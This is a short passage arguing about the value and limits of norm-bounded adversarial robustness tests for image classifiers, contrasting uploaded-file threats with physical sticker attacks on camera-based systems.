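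There is still a good case for keeping the norm-bounded test. Its limit is precise, so anyone can check whether a changed picture is allowed and compare two defences on equal terms. Realistic limits such as "the advert must remain attractive" are much harder to measure. Kaufmann and colleagues rejected many earlier attacks based on generative models, partly because those attacks' changes are hard to bound, and put norm limits on the settings of their own effects.

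Passing the test is also a minimum requirement for anyone who accepts uploaded files. An attacker who can upload any picture can upload one with small pixel changes, so a defence that fails at 8/255 isn't robust to that attacker in general. The score is relevant to other attacks too, since robustness to norm-bounded changes correlated with robustness to the unforeseen attacks across the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested.

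The argument is weaker for a system that gets its images only from its own camera. A PGD result doesn't show whether an attacker standing in front of that camera would succeed. The attacker can't set each pixel separately, as PGD does, but may use a sticker that changes some pixels by far more than the tested budget. The developer of such a system needs a separate test with printed objects, photographed from realistic distances and angles.
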